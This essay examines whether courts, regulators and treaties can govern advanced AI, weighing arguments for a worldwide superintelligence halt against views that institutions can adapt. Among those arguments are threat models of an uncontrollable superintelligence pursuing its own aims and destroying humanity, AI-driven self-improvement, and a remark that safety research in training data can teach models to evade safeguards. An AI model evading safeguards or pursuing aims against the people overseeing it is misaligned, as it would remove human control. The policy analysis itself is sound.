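# Whether Existing Institutions Are Adequate to Govern Advanced AI

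## What it would mean for institutions to be adequate

Advanced AI means the most capable general AI systems now in use or development, and the stronger ones their developers expect to build next. Its governance consists of the laws, treaties, company rules and public bodies that shape how people make and use these systems. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the research field, defines the aim broadly as helping the world "choose the role of advanced AI systems in its future".

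Most of the institutions that would have to govern advanced AI are much older than the technology. An institution here is a lasting set of rules and bodies that shapes what people, firms or states do, such as a court, a regulator, an election or a treaty. People who study AI disagree about whether existing institutions are good enough for the job, and they disagree more sharply about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. If existing institutions are good enough, governing AI is mostly a matter of ordinary legislation and patience. If they are not, somebody has to build better ones quickly, hold the technology back until they exist, or find a way to rely on them less.

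An expert panel set up by the UN General Assembly published its first findings in July 2026. UN News (2026) wrote in its summary that today's governance systems "were not designed for technology evolving this quickly". That is surely right, but it does not settle whether they are adequate. Courts applied the law of negligence to motor cars, for example, although nobody had designed it for them.

### Adequate to what?

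We can only judge an institution against a specific task. A town's fire service with ten engines, for example, is adequate for ordinary house fires but not for a town-wide fire. Its crews reach any address within eight minutes, and an ordinary house fire needs two engines for an hour. The service can therefore fight five such fires at once, and it will put out nearly all of them before they spread next door. But if a dry gale carried burning debris across the town and sixty houses caught fire within an hour, the crews would be just as skilled but would need 120 engines. Water pressure would also drop as more hydrants opened, and the neighbouring towns that would normally lend a crew would be fighting the same fire.

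An institution is adequate to a task if it can perform that task reliably and in the time available. Time matters because even a flawless fire crew has failed if it arrives after the roof has fallen in. The reliability required depends on how much harm a failure would do. A 90% success rate might be respectable for a fire crew saving houses, but it would be disastrous for a chemical works containing leaks.

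The example also shows why a good record can mislead. The service handles five fires at once as well as it handles one, but that record doesn't show how it would handle sixty. Knowing that an institution is inadequate also doesn't tell us how to fix the problem. Fifty more engines might help, but so might brick walls, wider streets and a building code.

The same holds for AI. A regulator may be able to check whether a bank's credit-scoring software treats applicants fairly, since complaints come in one at a time and the bank can reverse a wrong decision. The same regulator may have no way to stop a company from training a system that the company cannot control. Diallo (2026) complains in *Policies Do Not Implement Themselves* that the UN panel recommends many sensible things for institutions to do without first asking, "What makes an institution capable of doing these things?"

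### Four functions

Arguments about whether institutions can adequately govern advanced AI mostly concern four functions. One is keeping to a plan for decades. A ban on some kind of AI training achieves little if the next government lifts it, and in most democracies a parliament cannot bind its successors. Such a plan also burdens people who vote now, while many of those who would benefit are too young to vote or not yet born.

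Another function is to create trust between rivals, so that each can rely on the other's conduct whatever it thinks of the other's intentions. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, describes obstacles to this in the United States and China, the two countries it considers most important. It argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its own industry by international agreement when it could regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that would give third parties access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

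Institutions also have to limit concentrated power, meaning control by one person or a small group that others can no longer check or remove. Elections, independent courts and competition law all serve this purpose. AI could make power harder to limit, because a government or firm with enough capable AI might need fewer soldiers, officials and employees, and so have less reason to fear that they will refuse to cooperate.

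The remaining function is collective reasoning, which is how a group gathers evidence, argues, forecasts and reaches a judgement it can act on. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written at the request of governments, describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

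These functions depend on each other. Trust between rivals requires collective reasoning, because they can hardly agree on limits without some shared estimate of the danger. The functions also conflict in one respect, because a body strong enough to hold every state and firm to a plan for thirty years would itself be a great concentration of power that someone would have to be able to check.

### Why parties that would all gain may fail to cooperate

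Coordination means several parties acting on a shared plan that none could carry out alone. It can fail in more than one way, even when everybody would be better off if it succeeded. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, which could be firms or states, must each decide whether to hold back or race ahead. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for A. B's numbers are the same with the roles reversed.

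| What A and B do | A's result in a collective action problem | A's result in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| A races, B holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| A holds back, B races | 0 | 0 |

The middle column shows a collective action problem, in which each party does better by not contributing, though all do worse if none contributes than if all do. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A races whatever it expects of B, B does the same, and they end with 1 each when they could have had 3. Only a change in the results, such as a fine for racing or a payment for restraint, would help them, because each would still do better by racing even with more information about the other.

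The only difference in the right-hand column is that racing alone now brings 2, less than the 3 from joint restraint. This makes it an assurance game, in which each party will cooperate if it is sure that the other will. If B holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p to A on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is therefore the better choice when p is above one half. If being the only one to hold back were a catastrophe, worth −4 instead of 0, p would have to be above five sixths (about 83%). Two parties that both want restraint may race anyway, because neither can be that confident in the other.

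Which column describes advanced AI depends on what one believes about the technology. In Chatham House's account, the competition is driven by the prospect of superintelligence that gives the winner an advantage no rival could match. A government that believes this would value winning at 4, while one that expects the winner to lose control of its own system would value it well below 3. So when engineers argue about whether people can control such systems, they are also arguing about which game the great powers are playing. The powers may disagree about the answer, and an inspection scheme that would satisfy a government in the assurance game offers nothing to one that wants to win.

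A further difficulty is the commitment problem: a party cannot make others believe that it will keep a promise once it would gain by breaking it. Suppose a firm sincerely promises to stop training its models when they reach a capability threshold, a level of AI ability that triggers an agreed measure. Two years later it has such a model, which is worth more than everything else the firm owns, and competitors are close behind. Everybody could foresee this when the firm made the promise, so nobody relied on it, and competitors who might have made the same promise in return did not. Contracts solve the problem for a house buyer because a court can take the house if the buyer stops paying. No court can do anything comparable to a great power. Verification, which means checking by inspection or measurement that the parties are doing what they agreed, exposes a breach but does not by itself impose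 a loss on the party responsible. The prospect of losing future cooperation can deter a breach if the parties care enough about the future.

The commitment problem also arises within states, as when a leader asks for emergency powers and promises to give them back.

### What is unusual about AI as a thing to govern

Plenty of technologies raise problems of cooperation. AI has several features that make them harder, and one that may make them easier.

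AI's abilities change within months. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks this by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and estimating the length of task at which an AI agent would succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) explains the measure and reports that, in the original data, this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the doubling time at four to seven months. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most real work, so the trend doesn't measure AI's general usefulness. Since May 2026, METR has also marked its estimates above 16 hours as unreliable because its set contains too few long tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities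 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) also mentions the difficulty of measurement.

AI may now be speeding up its own development. In the autumn of 2026, METR studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The uncertainty range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, but even the low end was faster than before.

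Laws usually move more slowly. The European Union finalised its AI Act in 2024 after years of negotiation. Bans on eight practices, including social scoring, applied from February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, were to follow, but in 2026 the EU postponed most of them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). At the doubling times above, the length of task that AI can handle would grow between five-fold and sixteen-fold in 16 months. Yet the same package shows legislators moving much faster on a narrow and obvious harm. It added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people. The European Parliament (2026) approved it in June, and the ban takes effect in December.

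Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the United Nations panel, so companies make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. Chatham House compares an estimated $527 billion of capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 with the €1 billion that the EU allotted to enforcing and implementing its AI Act. The comparison is loose, since aviation and food regulators don't spend as much as their industries either. Regulators' lack of information is a more serious problem. The United Nations panel found that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. Outside assessors face limits even when a company invites them in. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the assessors unusual access but then redacted most of the evidence they had found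 most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions, but readers cannot check its reasoning.

The same systems serve good and bad ends. AI has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use the results, some of them to design drugs and vaccines. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A rule against the underlying knowledge would restrict both the researchers and the novices. Nobody has a good figure for how much AI use is harmful. Even for well-documented abuses such as fraud and blackmail, Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data.

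Each nuclear weapon needs its own supply of enriched material, but a trained AI model is a file that can be copied for little more than the cost of storage. When a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its parameters, the developer can't recall it or see what users do with it. The United Nations panel rates such a developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none". Developers of closed models have far more control, though the panel considers that insufficient too. Releasing an open-weight model by mistake is close to permanent, which leaves little room for the usual method of regulating after something has gone wrong.

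Compute, the chips and processing time used to train and run AI, is concentrated in a few places. Of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, the United States had 75%, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. The supply chain is even more concentrated. The United Nations panel lists three steps at which a single company has 80% or more of the world market: ASML in the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in making those chips, and NVIDIA in designing the ones for AI. This concentration may help because a handful of governments could count and control the hardware for the largest training runs, which they could never do with software. But it also puts that power in very few hands, and controlling hardware is less effective once a model is finished, since running a copy takes much less hardware than training the original.

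### The positions and the questions between them

There are four positions on whether existing institutions are adequate to govern advanced AI. Some people think they are not, and that the world should halt the development of advanced AI until they are. Defenders of existing institutions reply that courts, regulators and treaties have adapted to dangerous technologies before and can do so again as evidence comes in. Others accept that the institutions fall short but expect AI itself to supply much of the missing capacity by helping people forecast, negotiate and check on each other. Others see concentrated power as the greatest danger, including the power of whoever enforces a halt, and want many independent parties to keep hold of the technology.

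Part of what divides them is technical: how soon superintelligence might arrive, and how hard it would be to control. *Advanced AI Governance* treats different views on such points, on who will build the systems and on when governance can work, as the cruxes beneath different strategies. The questions about institutions are these:

- Do states and democracies keep commitments that run for decades, through changes of government and with the costs coming first?
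- Can rivals keep an agreement when neither trusts the other and no court stands over them?
- Can anyone contain concentrated power once AI has strengthened it, including the power of the body that enforces the rules?
- Can societies reason together well enough to recognise a danger while the evidence is still incomplete?
- Do dangerous incidents bring action in time? Chatham House thinks that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, which is some comfort if the crisis is one that people can recover from.

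## The view that institutions are inadequate and advanced AI should be halted

The case for halting AI began as a complaint about how badly the world handles easier problems. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, published *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence*. The essay describes a meeting where influential people traded ideas for improving the world. Somebody suggested that countries copy each other's best practices. For example, some countries seemed to get many more organ donors by presuming consent unless people opted out, so others could do the same. Everybody agreed that this was obviously right and would never happen, and they moved on. The essay concludes, "This is not a civilization that should be playing with self-improving AGIs." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a machine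 that could do most human jobs.

An anecdote is weak evidence, and England and the Netherlands both adopted opt-out organ donation in 2020. MIRI conceded that it had not settled the question and that humanity had avoided nuclear war. But its more general reason for pessimism was that people usually get things right by learning from dozens or hundreds of failures, and they may get only a few with a machine that can outwit them. Competition also discourages caution. MIRI cited the economist Thomas Schelling's example of hockey players, who would vote for a helmet rule in a secret ballot but leave their own helmets off because playing without one gives them a slight edge.

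### Why obvious improvements do not happen

Yudkowsky turned the complaint into a theory in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), which is about how to guess where a society will fail at something that nearly everybody wants. One of his main examples is babies who cannot digest food and are fed by drip. The standard American mixture took all its fat from soybean oil, which has the wrong mix of fatty acids, and babies suffered liver and brain damage. In a study he cites, 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 who received fish oil after their livers were already damaged. Yet in 2012 only one American hospital could provide a better mixture, and nobody could legally sell it across state lines.

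Nobody wanted this to happen. Yudkowsky traces such failures to three causes, all of which were present here. One is that decision-makers often gain little by deciding better. A large trial would have settled the matter, but journals and universities reward the first discovery of an effect, so the researchers who confirmed it would have earned little credit. Another is that knowledge fails to reach the people who could act on it. A doctor who knows that babies are dying sounds much like the hundreds of other people demanding attention for a cause, just as the honest seller of a good used car sounds like the seller of a bad one.

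The remaining cause is bad equilibria, which give the book its title. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone, and some equilibria are bad for everyone in them. Universities hire researchers who publish in prestigious journals, so researchers send their best work to those journals, which keeps them prestigious. A researcher who adopts better statistical methods than the journals accept fails to get hired and does not improve science.

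The Food and Drug Administration approved a fish-oil product in 2018, so the system did correct itself, but too late to help many babies.

Yudkowsky sees the AI industry as stuck in a similar way. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he argues that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to close the laboratory for safety reasons, Google would replace him, and that if Google gave up AI research, its researchers would join other companies.

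### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Badly run societies can survive for centuries if none of their mistakes is fatal. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how inventing a new technology could be a fatal mistake. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck and points out that we cannot un-invent a technology. Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, no government could have kept the method secret for long or controlled access to the materials.

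The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three parts:

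- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everybody condemns.
- No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

If anyone could build a nuclear bomb at home, the danger would come from the few people who couldn't be deterred from using one. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, which would be over 8,000 people today, and the police would have to catch nearly all of them before they acted. A weapon that gave victory to whoever struck first would instead be dangerous because ordinary governments would have a motive to use it, and watching their citizens more closely wouldn't help. Bostrom notes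 that a race to build superintelligence could create the same kind of danger, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to somebody more reckless.

Bostrom considers giving up technological development altogether "exceedingly unpromising", though he would have people avoid particularly dangerous lines of research. He argues that changing people's motives would achieve little where a handful of exceptions could cause disaster. The remaining remedies are much more effective preventive policing, to stop individuals, and much stronger global governance, to restrain states. He thinks only the two together would protect civilisation against most black balls. He doubts that the world could wait for the danger to become obvious, since such institutions take years to build and the warning might come only days ahead.

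Bostrom does not conclude that the world should build them, nor does he call for a halt to AI. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether the protection would be worth the risk of tyranny. His analysis supports the view that institutions are inadequate, but it also makes a halt look difficult, because he finds that the world lacks the global authority that would normally enforce one.

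### From inadequacy to prohibition

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, believe that superintelligence would be a black ball, though they don't use that term. According to *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the magazine The Argument, their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has three explicit premises: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this are doomed. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) explains why they expect the AI to have such aims. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until an AI model performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the model would pursue in a new situation.

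If this is right, most ordinary regulation is useless against superintelligence, because such regulation reduces harm a little at a time. Blocking one coal-fired power station, for example, slightly reduces global warming. Yudkowsky argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would save nobody, and neither would a ban that didn't cover Iceland, since a superintelligence built there would kill people everywhere. He therefore wants a worldwide law that confines specialised AI chips to a limited number of data centres under international supervision. Under his proposal, if a state built an unsupervised data centre and diplomacy failed, the other powers would destroy it from the air.

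In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, describes how the United States responded to an AI model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The government set up voluntary pre-release reviews and barred foreigners from using the model and its scaled-back public version. Miotti objects that such measures treat AI as a weapon in somebody's hands, whereas a superintelligence would pursue its own aims and nobody knows how to control one. He does not trust the companies either. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, Bilge and Miotti (2026) cite a report that OpenAI dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous. The company had just announced that it could no longer rule out its most dangerous rating for one model's hacking ability.

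The proposal is to halt first and build institutions afterwards. *A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti co-wrote, would prevent superintelligence for 20 years, set up international oversight that can survive rivalry between states, and then develop powerful AI under human control. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, takes a milder position. Axios reported in *First look* (2026) that the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040, so that the world is ready.

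Some legislators now agree with the campaigners. TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a US Senate proposal under which developers could face 20 years in prison. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support a ban, but the government answered that this was not the right approach.

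Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. A superintelligence that people built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone.
2. Companies are trying to build one, and nobody knows how close the point of no return is.
3. Existing institutions cannot manage this development safely, because they learn from failures and the first serious failure could be the last.
4. If development continues, superintelligence will arrive before better institutions or better ways of controlling AI.
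5. Existing institutions can bring about a worldwide halt and maintain it until those improvements arrive. (This is the weakest premise.)
6. Governments should therefore halt development now.

Premise 1 attracts the most objections. Kraus, for instance, suggests that AI systems too weak to be dangerous might help people make stronger ones safe, generation by generation. But the argument doesn't require premise 1 to be close to certain, since even a 10% chance of extinction would justify drastic measures. Premise 5 is weaker because premise 3 counts against it. MIRI doubted that the world could even copy a policy on organ donation, yet a halt would require the world to stop one of its most valuable industries everywhere for decades.

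### Whether a halt needs the coordination that is missing

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that governments are good at stopping things. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of their book's online supplement, they say that the United States strictly regulates new drugs, housing, nuclear power and hairdressing, for which every state requires a licensing exam. They think governments regulate many of these things far too much.

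This reply is stronger than it may seem, because an institution can manage a technology very badly and still be able to stop it. In the case of the babies, the regulator kept unapproved products off the market so effectively that it kept out the one that worked. But a national regulator can rely on courts and police and needs no foreign government's consent. The list shows that the United States could stop its own companies, which is much less than premise 5 requires.

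In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a government that understood the danger of advanced AI would have no incentive to race, because countries do not seek their own destruction. They accept that a reckless government might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of gaining great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone.

In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, developers A and B each get 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 4 if they race alone and 0 if only the other races. Now suppose that a race, whether by one or both, has some chance of killing everyone, and that each developer values this outcome at −10, also an invented number.

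| Chance that a race kills everybody | A's average result if it races and B holds back | How likely B must be to hold back before A does better by holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3 | A does better by racing in any case |
| 20% | 1.2 | more than 31% |
| 80% | −7.2 | more than 2% |
| 100% | −10 | A never gains by racing |

At a 20% risk, A gets 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 by racing alone, well below the 3 it gets if both hold back. But if B races, A gets −1.2 by racing and −2 by holding back, because holding back no longer protects it.

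Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that fear removes most of the problem. The more dangerous both sides believe the race to be, the less they need to trust each other. But the incentive to race disappears entirely only if death is certain, and at a 5% risk, A races whatever B does. A government that counted extinction as much worse than −10 would hold back at lower risks. Weakening premise 1 to a 5% risk may therefore still persuade a philosopher that the world should stop, while leaving each government better off racing.

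Dasdan (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI development is a collective action problem as long as each competitor gains by racing, whatever the others do. On most of eight criteria, Dasdan rates AI as harder to coordinate on than the successful cases of arms control. These ratings are Dasdan's own judgements, and if governments became frightened of AI, racing might no longer be their better choice regardless of what others do.

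A halt may require little trust between rival governments, but it does require them to agree that the danger is grave, though nobody has yet experienced it. Yudkowsky and Soares more or less accept this when they write that the real obstacle is that "people don't understand the threat". Yudkowsky's own theory gives a reason to doubt that people will come to understand it, since a true warning sounds much like all the others. He and Soares also don't expect an accident to persuade people. Kraus quotes their remark that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks".

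### Whether a ban is easier than continuing management

Supporters of a halt also argue that managing AI as it advances would require coordination too, perhaps more than a halt would. Regulators in every relevant country would have to judge correctly every time whether a new model was safe, using tests that may not reveal the danger. Under a ban, they would only have to find out whether anyone was building a prohibited model. Negotiators could agree on what to ban without first agreeing on what makes a model safe.

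Compliance with a ban would also be comparatively easy to verify, at least for now, because few companies can make the necessary chips and, Miotti adds, the largest data centres use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite images. Miotti considers a ban "well within the reach of existing tools of statecraft". MIRI similarly judges that its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but admits that the political will does not yet exist.

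This argument is convincing for today's huge training runs, but less so for everything else a halt would have to cover. Yudkowsky and Soares would let people keep current chatbots and would allow supervised medical AI. Inspectors would then have to make sure that the chips running these services were not also training something stronger, and somebody would have to decide when a medical system had become too general. A halt would therefore still require continuing management, though of far fewer models.

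The two also want to ban research that could lead to superintelligence, because better methods could reduce the computing power needed to build it. Satellites cannot detect new methods, and Miotti himself thinks that within a few years the necessary resources could shrink so much that monitoring becomes impossible.

The nuclear precedent also supports a halt less than it appears to. Miotti, Yudkowsky and Soares all cite successful efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but Bostrom stresses that decades of negotiation brought only limited disarmament. Like disarmament, a halt to AI would apply to the leading countries too, and they have the most to give up.

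The halt would also have to last. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a monitoring regime cannot last forever and that the world will need another way out, such as making people intelligent enough to solve the problem of controlling AI. They suggest that 80 years might well be enough.

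## The view that existing institutions can adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to change society over decades, with many chances to notice and correct mistakes. Supporters of a halt, by contrast, think humanity may get only one attempt at superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI much as they did with earlier technologies, without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal.

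### Invention, application and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. What they call innovation turns a method into a product, such as a tool that writes computer code. Diffusion, the spread of such products through society, takes longest because firms have to reorganise their work, retrain their staff and sometimes wait for the law to change.

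Electricity took about 40 years to make factories much more productive. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric power source and left the rest of the factory as it was, which gained them little. The large gains came when they realised that electric power could go wherever they needed it, and rebuilt their factories around the production line.

Diffusion is even slower where mistakes can kill people. The medical software company Epic made a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied in part on whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly.

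The argument for adaptation is that AI does most of its good and harm when people use it, so regulators need to keep up with use rather than with invention. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on AI's power are external, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. In a lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan gave the example of clinical trials, which often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, however good AI becomes at designing drugs.

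### Adoption in 2026

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) described its use by American workers as "widespread but shallow". Their national survey found it in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers used it. Use differed considerably among people doing very similar work, so AI's abilities are not the only limit on its use.

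*When will average people feel AI's impact?* (Lambert, 2026) called AI "a rounding error in everyday life". In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians that people were adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable.

Narayanan thinks unreliability is part of the explanation. An AI agent that completes 70% of its tasks is useful if a firm knows which 70%, but much less useful if it might fail at any of them. His team found that over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

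These figures support the claim that diffusion is slow across the economy. But the survey was conducted less than four years after the release of ChatGPT, so its results are as consistent with a ten-year transition as with a forty-year one. The figures also cover the whole workforce, and the danger may begin in a small part of it. An AI company can use its newest model for AI research without first having to persuade a hospital or a parliament. METR concluded that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

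In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Slow diffusion therefore gives schools and medical regulators time to adapt, but it gives much less to anyone who has to stop a cyberattack or supervise an AI laboratory.

Narayanan says his framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. He and Kapoor admit they are more likely to be wrong if that happens. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research in first tests, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. This is compatible with METR's finding, because AI can speed up human researchers a great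 deal before it can replace them.

### Dangers that people have governed before

Competition has often made companies careless about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor cite American steamboats, mines, meatpacking and early aviation, where firms could save money by neglecting safety while passengers, workers or customers suffered the harm. Regulation made the firms bear the cost of that harm, and they stopped competing by neglecting safety. In the game described earlier, this corresponds to a government changing the outcomes so that companies no longer gain by racing.

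They argue that safety has also been a commercial advantage in self-driving cars. Waymo, which was cautious, leads the market. Its more aggressive competitor Cruise fell behind, partly because it lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think regulation played a small but helpful part, through fairly light rules and the threat of revoking licences. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI* similarly recommends building AI governance into the existing mandates of government agencies.

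Unlike these companies, rival states have no government above them. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Robinson also signed a statement giving the United Nations an essential role, issued by The Elders, a group of former leaders.

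The eradication of smallpox is probably the best example for this view. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together against the disease during the Cold War, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. But neither superpower gained anything from outbreaks abroad, whereas both the United States and China hope to gain from advanced AI. The nuclear treaties are a closer parallel, but their record is more mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so it is of little help here.

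Many successful adaptations also involved founding new institutions. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026) describes how industrial America created competition law, independent regulators and a professional civil service, and how 44 countries agreed at Bretton Woods on a framework that included the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. It warns that such changes took decades of deliberate investment and that AI's abilities now advance much faster than institutions do. Kapoor and colleagues likewise wrote in November 2026 that existing institutions are a source of stability but "need serious reforms". Their view, then, is that societies can repair their institutions as they go, which is a much weaker claim than that the institutions are already adequate.

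### Small decisions instead of a master plan

Caleb Watney, head of public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, doubts that any single treaty, law or technical breakthrough will settle the matter. His *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026) takes its title from the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in 1955 whether humanity could survive its own technology. Von Neumann thought bans would fail because useful and harmful technologies were too closely linked.

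Watney's main reason is that nobody knows which rules to fix in place. Two or three years ago, AI safety researchers generally wanted to include their own research in the data used to train models, so that the models would understand what people wanted from them. The emerging view now is that this research should be left out, because it can teach models to evade safeguards. A law requiring its inclusion would have entrenched a mistake.

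Watney would rather have institutions that learn quickly and make reversible decisions. His suggestions include independent auditors, a body that investigates AI accidents as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, and proper funding for the American government's AI testing centre. The centre would need about $84 million a year, which is very little for the federal government. He blames inertia, other priorities and a lack of political attention for the failure to provide it. This explanation is awkward for his view because it resembles MIRI's complaint about organ donation. A government that puts off cheap, uncontroversial improvements may not manage expensive ones.

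Watney takes the danger seriously and isn't confident that the world is on the right track. He notes that the world had a quarter of a century to build institutions for governing nuclear weapons, and that at least twice, avoiding nuclear war still depended on the judgement of a single Soviet officer. He expects the world to have far less time with AI, perhaps only a few years to do what would normally take a decade of trial and error.

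### Ostrom's rules for sharing without a ruler

A world of small decisions has no central authority, so it seems prone to collective action problems. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, showed that such problems can often be solved. Many scholars had assumed that people sharing a pasture or a fishery would ruin it unless the state or a private owner took charge. Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that had managed such resources themselves, in some cases for centuries, as well as others that had failed.

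In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers used to fight over the best fishing spots. They agreed to draw lots each September for a list of named spots. Each boat then moved one spot along every day, so everybody got a turn at the good ones. Anyone who took a spot out of turn would meet the fisher whose turn it was. The fishers worked out these rules through more than a decade of trial and error.

Ostrom found eight principles that most of the lasting arrangements shared:

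- Everyone knows who may use the resource and what its limits are.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people's duties are in proportion to their benefits.
- Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
- Those who monitor compliance are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise for repeated or serious offences.
- People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
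- Governments respect the users' right to make their own rules.
- In larger systems, small groups work within bigger ones.

Few companies have enough chips for the largest training runs, so there is a clear boundary around who can do them, but not around who can have the resulting abilities. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so people outside a club of leading developers would soon have similar abilities. The boundary is also in the wrong place, because an AI developer's mistakes may mainly harm people who have no say in the club's rules, whereas fishers who overfish ruin their own fishery.

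Monitoring partly works. Rival developers have good reason to watch each other, as the fishers did, and inspectors can count chips. But outsiders cannot see what a company is training, and even METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic, could not publish most of its best evidence.

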